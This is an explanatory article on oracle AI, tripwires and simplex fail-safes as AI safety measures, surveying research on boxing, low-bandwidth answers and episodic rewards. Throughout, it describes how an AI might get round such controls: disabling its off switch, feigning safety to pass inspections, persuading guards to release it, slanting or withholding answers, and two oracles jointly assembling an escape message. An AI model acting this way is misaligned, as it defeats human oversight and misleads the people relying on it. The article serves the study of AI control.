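# Oracle AI, tripwires and fail-safe architectures as ways to make general AI easier to make safe

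## What are oracles, tripwires and fail-safes meant to make easier?

Oracles, tripwires and fail-safes are safeguards that AI safety researchers have proposed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could pursue its goals across a very wide range of situations, not just in one domain such as chess. An oracle only answers questions. A tripwire stops a system when a warning sign appears. A fail-safe moves a system to a safe condition when some part of it misbehaves, for instance by handing control to a simpler backup. All of them leave the system's goals largely as they are and change its surroundings. This is attractive because nobody knows how to write down goals that stay good in every situation a general system might meet.

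### Why a badly specified goal is dangerous

Most of the worry concerns agents. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts in some environment. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) adds that an artificial agent has goals and beliefs, and behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve its goals. When researchers write that an AI "wants" something, they usually mean that it behaves this way, without implying that it has feelings.

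Designers often express a goal as a reward, a number that the system receives for what it does and that training pushes it to increase. The outcome of an action is rarely certain, so an agent compares actions by expected value. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. A one-in-ten chance of 50 points has an expected value of 5. An episode is one run of the system, after which nothing can change its reward. An episode can be a game of chess or a year of managing a warehouse.

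Problems arise when the reward doesn't match the designer's intention. Russell and colleagues use a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. The designer should have rewarded the robot for a clean floor. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects examples from real experiments. One agent was rewarded for minimising the number of tomatoes it could see that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick when the agent let go, so it stood the brick on end and let it fall.

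A weak system with a bad goal does little harm, but a strong one could do a great deal. Thorstad also quotes an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible induces tumours in every living person, since that is the quickest way to run the trials. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a system clever enough to do this would not necessarily see that it shouldn't. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning. According to his orthogonality thesis, such skill can serve more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't predict which ones developers will build.

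Bostrom's second thesis is that very different final goals call for some of the same intermediate ones. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it continues to exist and keeps the goal. Resources also help with nearly any goal. Researchers call these intermediate goals instrumental because the agent pursues them as means. The standard example is a chess robot described by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that the robot will act to prevent anyone from turning it off unless its designers take great care, because it can't play chess once it is off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot has reason to acquire resources, since it needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors.

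An example with invented numbers shows how a robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody made survival part of its goal. Suppose the robot earns one point for each game it wins, an episode lasts 100 games, and it wins nine games in ten. Its expected reward is 90. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the operator will switch it off before the first game, the expected reward drops to 0.8 × 90 = 72. If the robot can disable the switch in the time it takes to play one game, it has 99 games left and an expected reward of 89.1, so a system that maximises expected reward disables the switch. The robot can have a reason to acquire resources too. Better hardware that takes two games to obtain but raises the win rate to 95 per cent gives an expected reward of 98 × 0.95 = 93.1, which is more than 90. The length of the episode also matters. If the operator only ever flips the switch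 after the hundredth game, the robot loses 0.9 of a point by disabling it and gains nothing.

It is unclear how far this carries over to real systems. Thorstad thinks that writers on the subject move too quickly between three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goal, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and, much more strongly, that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter as well. In the chess example, an agent that also counted tampering with the switch as a loss of 20 points would get 69.1 points from tampering and 72 from leaving the switch alone, so it would leave it alone.

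Thorstad adds that modern systems understand instructions far better than the examples suggest. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a language model can interpret "cure cancer" as people intend, but weaker evidence about what a system will do after long training that rewards something else, because answering a question about a plan is a different test from carrying one out.

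Formal attempts to settle the matter have had mixed results. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that if an agent's desires are picked at random, rationality biases it towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance, among other things. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Resistance to shutdown is therefore a real possibility with a clear mechanism, though these arguments do not show that it is inevitable. That possibility is reason enough to want safeguards, and they have to work even when the system has a reason to get around them.

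### The three designs

An **oracle** is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the standard treatment of the idea. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, since it far outperforms people at arithmetic but only displays the result. Engineers would put a more capable oracle in a box, meaning physical and software isolation that leaves answers as its only channel to the world. The box does not restrict what people do once they have read an answer.

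A **tripwire** is an automatic test that stops or restricts an AI when a preset warning sign appears. It works like a household circuit breaker, which cuts the supply before the wires get hot enough to start a fire but doesn't prevent a faulty kettle from drawing too much current. Similarly, a tripwire limits how long misbehaviour can continue. This is useful only if the warning sign appears before the serious harm and the shutdown is faster than the damage.

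A **fail-safe** is a design that moves to a safe condition when a part fails or misbehaves. The most relevant version here is the simplex architecture, in which a trusted monitor can take control from a capable but untrusted "advanced controller" and give it to a simple, verified "baseline controller". A driving-school car is similar. The learner drives while the instructor watches, and a second brake pedal lets the instructor stop the car whatever the learner is doing. The advanced controller may take any action while it is in control, but the monitor can take away its authority to act.

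Developers can combine these. For example, an oracle can run inside a box with many tripwires, and a tripwire can trigger the switch to a backup.

### The 2014 overview and its warning

The short passage that discusses oracles, tripwires and fail-safes together comes from *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* (2014). The piece is an introduction to the field from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the mathematics of intelligent agents. MIRI's page has no clear byline, but GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, lists the cross-posted version under Rob Bensinger.

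Bensinger writes that some basic architecture choices "may simplify the task of making AGI safer", giving oracles as an example of a restricted output channel and simplex architectures as an example of emergency tripwires and fail-safes. Bensinger divides early safety research into verification research, which develops ways to confirm that a system meets its specification, and requirements research, which asks what the specification should be. Checks on an AI's behaviour fall under requirements research. The copy of *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* on LessWrong has "safe" instead of "safer", but "safer" is easier to defend because a check can lower the risk from a system without making the system safe.

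Bensinger warns that checks on an AGI are a special challenge because designers need to "recruit the agent to help actively regulate itself". If they fail, the agent may use its problem-solving abilities to find loopholes in its restrictions.

Ordinary safety equipment does not have this problem, because an appliance such as a kettle does not study its circuit breaker. An AGI is useful because it can model its environment, which includes its safety mechanisms, the people who installed them and what those people believe. MIRI's overview gives the example of a program that predicts that passing human safety inspections would serve its goals, and therefore picks actions that make it look safer than it is. Bensinger adds that such a system need not deceive in anything like the way a human does, since its planning has merely identified a human mistake as useful.

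Omohundro had made much the same point six years earlier, and more bleakly. If designers put operating-system barriers around a system's code to stop it from rewriting itself, and rewriting the code would serve its goals, the system will treat the barriers as "problems to solve". If they give it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second agent to run the modified computations, or add a new layer of software on top of itself and make the changes there. Omohundro calls trying to block every such route hopeless and recommends working on the goals. The ten-minute talk was about very powerful systems and offered an argument but no experiments, so it doesn't show how capable a system must be before a given barrier stops working. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, expect that most oracles will be motivated to gain more control over the world,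 and oracles can pursue this through the answers they give.

Recruiting the agent requires, at a minimum, that defeating the check not raise the agent's expected reward, as it did for the chess robot. Bensinger's wording implies an agent that also actively helps, which might mean pointing out that its own alarm has stopped working. Researchers use the term corrigibility for the property of not resisting correction, interruption or shutdown. The reasoning risks becoming circular, because recruiting the agent means shaping what it wants, and the checks were supposed to spare designers that job. The checks may still save them work if "leave this switch alone" is much easier to instil than good conduct in general.

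### Limits on what a system can do, and on what it wants

Two approaches to making general AI safe are usually called capability control and motivational control. Capability control limits what a system can do, by isolating it physically or by restricting what it may learn and say. Motivational control tries to give it motives that keep it from doing harm even when it could. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, uses both terms and has a separate group, "checks and balances", for methods that catch a system in the early stages of dangerous behaviour. Tripwires belong in this group. These methods also affect motivation, because a system that expects to be caught has a reason to avoid dangerous behaviour.

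Although his paper is about boxing, Armstrong concludes that most of the room for improvement lies in controlling the AI's motivation. He considers capability control useful but thinks people probably know how to do it already, and he thinks checks and balances are probably too uncertain to rely on. A complete solution to motivation control would solve the oracle problem, because it would amount to a friendly AI. Partial progress also helps, since each method can be combined with the others.

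### What "simplify" means

Russell and colleagues describe a proof of an agent's safety as showing that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even with a valid proof, the agent can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong thing to ask for.

For an autonomous general agent, ψ has to be something like "acts well in every situation it may meet". Bensinger thinks that coding such criteria by hand looks "hopelessly difficult", and Russell and colleagues observe that even translating one body of law literally into a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) is far beyond anyone's ability. Each of the designs replaces this ψ with a much narrower one. An oracle must let nothing leave the machine except the text on a screen, a tripwire must stop the machine within a second of a specified sign appearing,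 and a simplex architecture must give the backup control whenever the monitor detects a problem. Engineers can write down these requirements, test them and in some cases prove that a system meets them.

Making the requirement ψ easier to meet tends to make the assumptions φ harder to secure. The small requirement for the oracle protects people only if they can read its answers without being led into harm. The tripwire protects them only if the warning sign comes before the damage, and the backup only if it has something safe to do when it takes over. Such assumptions are hard enough to secure against accidents, and here they must also hold against a system that may be looking for ways to make them fail.

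Securing a channel, recognising danger and building a backup are meant to be easier than specifying good goals, and Armstrong says they are, at least for oracles. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each give an autonomous AI different values, but they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Describing any group's values takes far more information than defining a safe oracle, so Armstrong guesses that the oracle is many orders of magnitude easier. The agreement is real, but the short definition may make the task look easier than it is. "Stays in its box" is brief in English because people already know what it means. Armstrong later lists what a rule-based version would have to count as the oracle itself: the machine, every copy of its code, slightly altered copies, code that behaves similarly, and collections of smaller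 programs that together act like it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, doubts the comparison. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he objects that an AI with fully good goals would manage the consequences of its own actions, whereas with an oracle, humans would have to do that while wielding powers no human could have invented. An oracle's advantage may also be temporary. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, anyone who can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI too, so whoever built a successful oracle could easily come to face the harder problem of making such an AI safe.

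## What harm can an AI do if it can only answer questions?

An oracle has no hands, bank account or internet connection, but it can still cause harm through people who act on its answers. A doctor may change a prescription because of an answer, and an engineer may build what an answer describes. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom start from this problem in *Thinking inside the box* and review the available precautions, most of which limit what the machine can communicate to its readers but still let some information through.

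### The box and its precautions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the machine runs on hardware in one place, such as a single computer, and that its operators can switch it off, reset it and restart it without damaging that hardware. They also assume that its background knowledge sits in a separate read-only module, which the operators can connect or disconnect to control what it knows when it answers a question. Today's chatbots don't fit these assumptions well. A language model stores its knowledge in the same numerical weights it uses to reason, and its developer may run thousands of copies in several data centres.

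The most basic precaution is physical isolation. The operators keep the computer in a secure room, give it no network connection and let nothing out except text on a screen. If they do this perfectly, the oracle cannot copy itself to another machine, move money or operate equipment. It can only influence whoever reads the screen. Engineers also understand isolation better than any other precaution, since armies and banks already keep some computers off every network. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommend it in all cases but say it is not enough.

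Operators can also reset the oracle to its starting state after each answer. Without memory of earlier sessions, it can't spend months learning which arguments work on a particular guard or feeding that guard a false story a little at a time. A reset also blocks bargains in which the oracle helps someone today in return for a promise of freedom next year. However, a reader who agrees to type a message into the next session gives the oracle back the memory that the operators erased. A reset also leaves the oracle's goals unchanged. If they concern the outside world, every fresh copy shares them and may be able to guess what earlier copies told people.

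A more ambitious idea is to run the AI in a simulated world without telling it that another exists. An AI that believes the simulation is all of reality has no reason to plan an escape, and researchers can watch what it does when it gains power there. But the AI may be better than its builders at spotting flaws in the simulation. Useful questions would also reveal the outside world. An oracle can't advise on malaria, for example, without data about real mosquitoes and real people. If no information passed between the simulation and the outside world, the AI would be harmless, but nobody could ask it anything. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that relying naively on a virtual world is dangerous, but they think sensible boxing is worth using with any design.

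They advise users to ask narrow questions with solutions that can be reversed. "Which of these three alloys resists corrosion best?" would qualify, because an engineer can test a sample in salt water and go back to the old alloy if the new one rusts. "How should we reorganise the economy?" would not. A narrow question leaves less room for a hidden aim, and a reversible solution limits the damage from a mistake. This precaution depends on restraint, though, and many of the most valuable questions are broad or have permanent consequences, such as how to design a vaccine that a billion people will receive.

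### What gets through a perfect box

Suppose the operators get all of this right, and a perfectly contained oracle advises a health ministry about a new virus. It could persuade the minister to connect it to the hospital network. It could recommend a treatment and leave out a serious side effect. It could correctly explain which small mutation would make the virus spread faster. Or it could give excellent advice that the ministry uses to protect the government's supporters while letting everyone else fall ill.

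Keeping an oracle in a box does nothing to prevent these four different problems: deliberate persuasion, slanted or withheld answers, true answers that are dangerous to know, and owners with bad intentions. An honest oracle would not manipulate the minister or hide the side effect, but it might still describe the mutation or serve a corrupt ministry.

### Could an AI talk its way out?

An oracle has a reason to manipulate people if its goals extend beyond its current answer, much as the chess robot has a reason to disable its off switch. People have long disagreed about whether such manipulation would succeed, and some think a guard can simply keep saying no.

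In 2002, Yudkowsky tested this view with role-plays. He played the AI, another person played a gatekeeper with the power to release it, and they talked by text in a private channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper for not releasing the AI. Nathan Russell, who played in March for $10, and David McFadzean, who played in July for $20, both released it.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules, which he says he had already followed. The AI player could not offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release counted only if the gatekeeper chose it knowingly. If the gatekeeper accepted a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape, the AI player still would not have won. In this respect the game was harder for the AI than reality would be. It was easier in other respects, because a single gatekeeper decided without consulting friends,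 and the AI player dictated the result of any test the gatekeeper ran within the story.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three later games played for much larger stakes. He won the first and lost the next two, bringing his total to three wins in five games. He says these gatekeepers seemed more curious than convinced that no AI could persuade them.

Only the players know what they said to each other. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, explained that if he published the transcripts, readers would tell themselves that they wouldn't have been convinced. This is a reasonable worry, but without the transcripts nobody else can check whether the winning argument would work on someone guarding a real AI, or whether it worked because the gatekeeper had only $10 to lose. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

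Other accounts of the game include Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, which reports one game as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Games in which the gatekeeper releases the AI make better stories and are probably more likely to be written up, so such posts are a poor basis for estimating a success rate. They are still some evidence that firm resolve is not enough, since Yudkowsky's first two opponents were determined not to release the AI and did so anyway.

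### How far AI conversation moves people

Experiments with real AI systems provide much better evidence, although none involves a guard and a box. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

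The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Personal information about the participant added less than one point to the effect. Under the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 per cent of these were inaccurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

Some participants in this study read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message, so the message had about 70 per cent of the conversation's effect (1 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 0.71). An operator who resets the AI after each answer therefore removes some of its persuasive power, but probably not most of it.

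Current AI models are better than skilled humans at persuading people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that.

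The researchers then limited the AI to about 50 words per message and a human typing speed. Its advantage over the same debaters, who had since received coaching, disappeared. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict an oracle's output, but the slower, shorter AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion. Participants also had little ability to spot falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the other party had lied or made things up. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

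An oracle that wants to get out needs someone to act, and changing that person's opinion may not be enough. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and by 19.7 in another. The researchers found no correlation between how much a set-up changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. Factual argument changed opinions the most but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. If this holds more widely, a laboratory that tests only its oracle's effect on opinions could badly misjudge what the oracle can get people to do.

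These numbers are limited evidence that an AI could persuade its guards. The participants were paid volunteers, and signing a petition takes little effort. Moving a volunteer by 15 points on a tax question is very different from getting a trained guard to break the one rule of the job. Guards would also expect the AI to try to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that giving participants a short general warning before a model tried to change their minds offered some protection.

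Not every change of mind is a sign of manipulation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 AI conversations with deliberative polls, in which citizens study and discuss an issue before giving an opinion. Individual views moved by roughly one point on a ten-point scale, and the average changes across 65 policy questions followed a pattern similar to that in the polls.

All of these experiments used systems much less capable than the ones that worry Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. They show that text alone can change what many people think and do, but they can't show whether a careful guard could resist a far better persuader.

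### Slanted and withheld answers

An oracle can influence people without winning an argument, because people who ask for advice often take it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the advice group said they had followed the advice, against 59.5 per cent of the control group. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. The figures are self-reported, and the high rate in the control group suggests that some people were generous about what counted as following advice. Discussing personal problems brought no lasting gain in well-being over discussing hobbies.

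If readers follow advice this readily, whoever chooses its slant has a lot of influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose an e-book to keep. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored", so the sponsored books were no better than the others. The table gives the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

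| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

The difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions was not statistically significant. When the chatbot hid its purpose, it lost some of its influence, which is mildly reassuring, but only 14.6 per cent of people reported any bias. A slant that sways an extra fifth of readers, most of whom don't notice it, would be very useful to an oracle with its own goals. The stakes were low, though, and people may choose a novel more casually than a cancer treatment.

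An AI's answers can also be slanted without any intention to persuade. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large Chinese hospital, in which randomly chosen patients were given access to a chatbot before they saw the doctor. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to be blamed for a bad drug recommendation than for an unnecessary scan.

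Doctors then prescribed in fewer visits, down 4.6 percentage points from 87 per cent, and ordered tests in more, up 2.7 points from 23 per cent. Only 17 per cent of the patients with access used the chatbot, so the drop in prescriptions among users was about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17). It isn't clear whether the patients were better or worse off, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary. But each warning about a side effect could be true while the advice as a whole still leaned one way. A fact-checker who checked each sentence separately would miss this slant, and omissions are even harder to catch.

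### What counts as an accurate answer?

The obvious remedy is to build an oracle whose only goal is accuracy, which requires a definition of accuracy that goes beyond truth. If a mayor asks how to end traffic deaths in the city, "Ban all vehicles" is a correct answer. If a doctor asks what will happen to a patient who takes a new drug, "The patient will eventually die" is also correct. At the other extreme, an oracle could print the predicted position of every molecule in the patient's body, which would be far more informative but no more useful.

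People avoid such answers by guessing what the questioner needs. A designer has to turn that guesswork into a rule, and simple rules go wrong. If the oracle is rewarded for each true statement, it can earn more by padding its answers with trivia. If it is rewarded when readers say they are satisfied, it can flatter them. A designer could instead test whether readers end up with correct beliefs, but then the reward would depend on the oracle's effect on people's minds, which the box was supposed to keep small.

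Any short answer also leaves out almost everything. Whether a drug's effect on sleep belongs in a two-sentence summary depends on how much the patient cares about sleep. For broad questions, a useful definition of accuracy therefore has to include some account of what people value, which oracle designers hoped to avoid. The problem is much smaller for a question such as "How many millimetres of rain will fall here tomorrow?", where the answer is a number that anyone with a rain gauge can check.

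### Dangerous truths and dangerous owners

Even with a good definition of accuracy, some answers would be dangerous because they are accurate, such as a correct recipe for a more contagious virus. Operators can refuse to ask for one, but they may get something similar by accident, for instance when a question about vaccines produces a method that also works for weapons. Somebody could screen the answers before anyone else reads them, but the screener would need to recognise the danger and would then know the recipe.

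An oracle's owners may also misuse it. Someone with exclusive access to a very capable oracle could ask it which shares will rise, how to win an election or how to design a better weapon. Hackenburg and colleagues see an early version of this risk in their results on debaters and canvassers. Persuasive AI could strengthen the groups that can afford the best systems, and companies that build the systems could skew public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Physical isolation may even make this worse, because it restricts the oracle to whoever controls access. The natural remedies, such as outside oversight and a public record of the questions, are institutional and have little to do with computer security.

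### Is a safe oracle easier to build than a safe general AI?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found their review of control methods "generally discouraging". Physical isolation was not enough, and each of the other methods was insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. They still see reasons to expect an oracle to be safer than an unrestricted AI. They argue that containment and accuracy are "strictly simpler" problems than general AI safety, and that a boxed system gives its operators more tools.

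Building a safe oracle AI can't be harder than building a general AI that acts well in every situation. Anyone who knew how to build the general AI could put it in a box and ask it questions, and it would stay there and give honest, helpful answers. A solution to the general problem would therefore solve containment and accuracy too. But knowing how to contain an AI and get accurate answers from it isn't enough to build one that could safely be let out.

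Even a contained and accurate oracle can be unsafe. It may still describe the mutation to the health ministry or help a dictator, and Yudkowsky's objection applies because people would have to notice the danger themselves. Containment and accuracy are only part of making an oracle safe, but the claim that this is easier compares them with the whole job of making another kind of general AI safe. The claim is most convincing for narrow technical questions, where accuracy is easy to define and mistakes are easy to undo. It is much weaker for questions about how to run an economy.

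Another objection is that even a perfectly safe oracle wouldn't stop another laboratory from building an unconfined AI. The first oracle would show competitors that such a system is possible, and they would have a reason to build one that acts directly, since it wouldn't have to wait for a person to read its answers and act on them.

Some supporters of oracles accept this and see the oracle as a way to gain a temporary lead. One careful group might have the only oracle for, say, six months and use its answers to work out how to make general AI safe before anyone else builds it. The plan is coherent, but it gives up much of what made the oracle attractive. The group would have to ask broad questions, act quickly on answers it may not fully understand, and hold a great deal of power while it did so.

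## How much does it help to allow only a few possible answers?

An oracle that writes free text can argue, flatter and leave things out. A low-bandwidth oracle can do much less of this, because it must choose its answer from a short list that people approved in advance. If a doctor asks it which of five antibiotics to give a patient, it can name one of the five, but it can't add an argument for connecting it to the internet.

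*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, a revised version of their *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*) assumes the worst about the oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it earns the highest possible reward by escaping from its box, and at least one possible output would let it escape. An unrestricted oracle would find that output and use it. A low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list L of approved answers, might also earn the most by escaping, but L doesn't contain the output it needs, so it chooses the answer in L that earns the highest reward.

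### Counting the possible messages

Engineers measure in bits how much information an answer can convey. One bit is a choice between two options, such as yes and no, and each further bit doubles the number of possible answers. A choice among m answers therefore carries at most log₂(m) bits. A list of 32 answers allows 5 bits, one of 1,024 allows 10, and one of a million allows about 20.

Free text allows far more answers. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, each word could carry 10 bits, so a 200-word message could carry 2,000 bits, enough for roughly 10⁶⁰² different messages. A committee that can think hard about each of 32 answers could never read more than a tiny fraction of these messages.

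Reviewers can draw up the list of allowed answers by approving each one separately, or by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing anything shorter. Estimating a length is more flexible because it lets the oracle express general answers, but the estimate is hard to trust because the danger of a message depends on what its readers will do with it. For example, if a guard has decided that "17" means "unlock the door", that number alone is a dangerous message.

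An oracle limited to short answers can also convey a lot over many questions. A thousand yes/no answers can carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of text at 8 bits per character. If an engineer asks an oracle 1,000 yes/no questions about how to build a machine, the oracle will have largely designed the machine, even though it never wrote more than one word at a time. Asking many questions makes the oracle more useful, since a short list of answers otherwise limits it to options that people have already thought of, but it also restores much of the influence that the list removed.

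Even a one-bit answer can have high stakes, such as the answer to "Is this radar signal an incoming missile?" Allowing fewer bits limits how finely an oracle can steer its readers, but the harm a single answer can do depends on what people have agreed to do when they get it.

### Why the reward has to end with the episode

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it crucial that the oracle's reward be episodic, meaning that the oracle tries to maximise only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

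Suppose an oracle answers 100 questions, earns one point for each answer marked correct and is right 80 per cent of the time. Answering honestly would earn it 80 points on average. Now suppose that a deliberately wrong answer to the first question would lead the operators to appoint a careless reviewer who marks everything correct. The oracle would lose the first point but earn all of the remaining 99, so an oracle that maximises its total score would give the wrong answer. An oracle that maximises only its reward for the current question would answer honestly, because the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.8 and the wrong one has 0.

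This assumes that designers can build an oracle with such a short horizon. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. One commenter there objected to arguments that assume a system seeks high reward and then predict its behavior from that. The commenter wanted arguments about which systems training will find. Even if operators reward each answer separately, training can still produce a system whose aims extend beyond one answer.

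### Two safe answers can make a dangerous message

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which a question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits, but the operators only trust messages of up to 5 bits. The operators might be tempted to ask two oracles for half of the answer each. Each oracle would choose from 32 options, which together give 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations.

The operators checked each answer only on its own. Suppose the approved list L contains 32 cleaning products, each safe to use on a kitchen floor, including bleach and a cleaner that contains ammonia. If one oracle names the bleach and the other names the ammonia cleaner, and somebody uses both at once, the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. Nobody reviewed the 1,024 possible pairs in L × L.

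Two oracles could produce a dangerous pair of answers by accident, but they may also have a reason to do it on purpose. Suppose Oracle 1 expects a reward of 0.9 for giving an honest half, 1 for an escape and 0 for a failed attempt. If the operators can't grade Oracle 1 until Oracle 2 has answered, Oracle 1 does better by supplying half of an escape message whenever it thinks Oracle 2 is more than 90 per cent likely to supply the other half. The oracles don't need to communicate to do this, because two copies of the same program may be able to predict each other quite well.

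The remedy is to check Oracle 1's half of the answer, finalize its reward and shut it down before starting Oracle 2. Nothing that happens afterwards can then raise Oracle 1's reward, so it has no reason to choose its answer for its later effects. This works only if the operators can check half an answer. Suppose the question is which of 1,024 sections of a pipeline is leaking. Oracle 1 can name one of 32 stretches, and engineers can close the valves at both ends and measure the pressure before they ask Oracle 2 for the exact section. But if the question is the combination of a safe, nobody can check the first half without trying the whole combination.

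Fixing the first reward removes Oracle 1's motive but doesn't make every pair safe. Its honest answer might be bleach, and Oracle 2 could still reply with the ammonia cleaner. However, the operators know the first answer before Oracle 2 replies, so they need to review only the 32 pairs that begin with bleach and can remove the dangerous replies from Oracle 2's list.

### The reward is part of the question

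A list of answers doesn't tell an oracle what the operators are asking. The reward does. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of a list of companies, with the implicit question of which company's shares will perform best over the next week. The operators take the oracle's choice o, wait a week, and then pay the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen one, with 1 for the best performer. With five companies, the best earns (5 − 1)/4 = 1. The others earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, in order.

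This formula rewards the oracle for naming the company with the best average rank, which is slightly different from the question in words. Suppose company A is equally likely to come first or last, and company B is certain to come second. Choosing A has an expected reward of 0.5 and choosing B has 0.75, so the oracle names B, which has no chance of being the best. An investor might still be happy with that answer. The reward also doesn't depend on how much money the companies gain or lose. If all five lose about half their value, the oracle still earns 1 for naming the one that lost slightly less.

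Naming a company can also push up its share price, because investors who hear the answer may buy. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers don't depend on anyone hearing them, such as which of five cities will get the most rain tomorrow. They also accept "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best when it speaks.

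Suppose being named by the oracle adds 3 percentage points to a company's return for the week. If the leading company would otherwise gain 10 per cent and the runner-up 4, naming the runner-up lifts it only to 7. The leader is still the best answer, so the question passes. If the two would otherwise gain 5 and 4 per cent, naming the runner-up lifts it to 7 and into first place. The oracle can earn the full reward by naming either company, so the question fails, and the oracle is partly deciding the result it is supposed to predict. The operators may not know which case they are in, because that depends on the returns they are asking about.

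Some answers are hard to grade even afterwards. If a charity asks an oracle which research project to fund and funds only that one, it never learns how the others would have done. Armstrong suggests also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the oracle if people judge a year later that its choice did better. This comparison makes the answer possible to grade, and the judges don't need to define success in advance. But Armstrong's example has a million projects, far too many for anyone to vet closely, and the oracle's answer affects the world for a year before anyone decides the reward.

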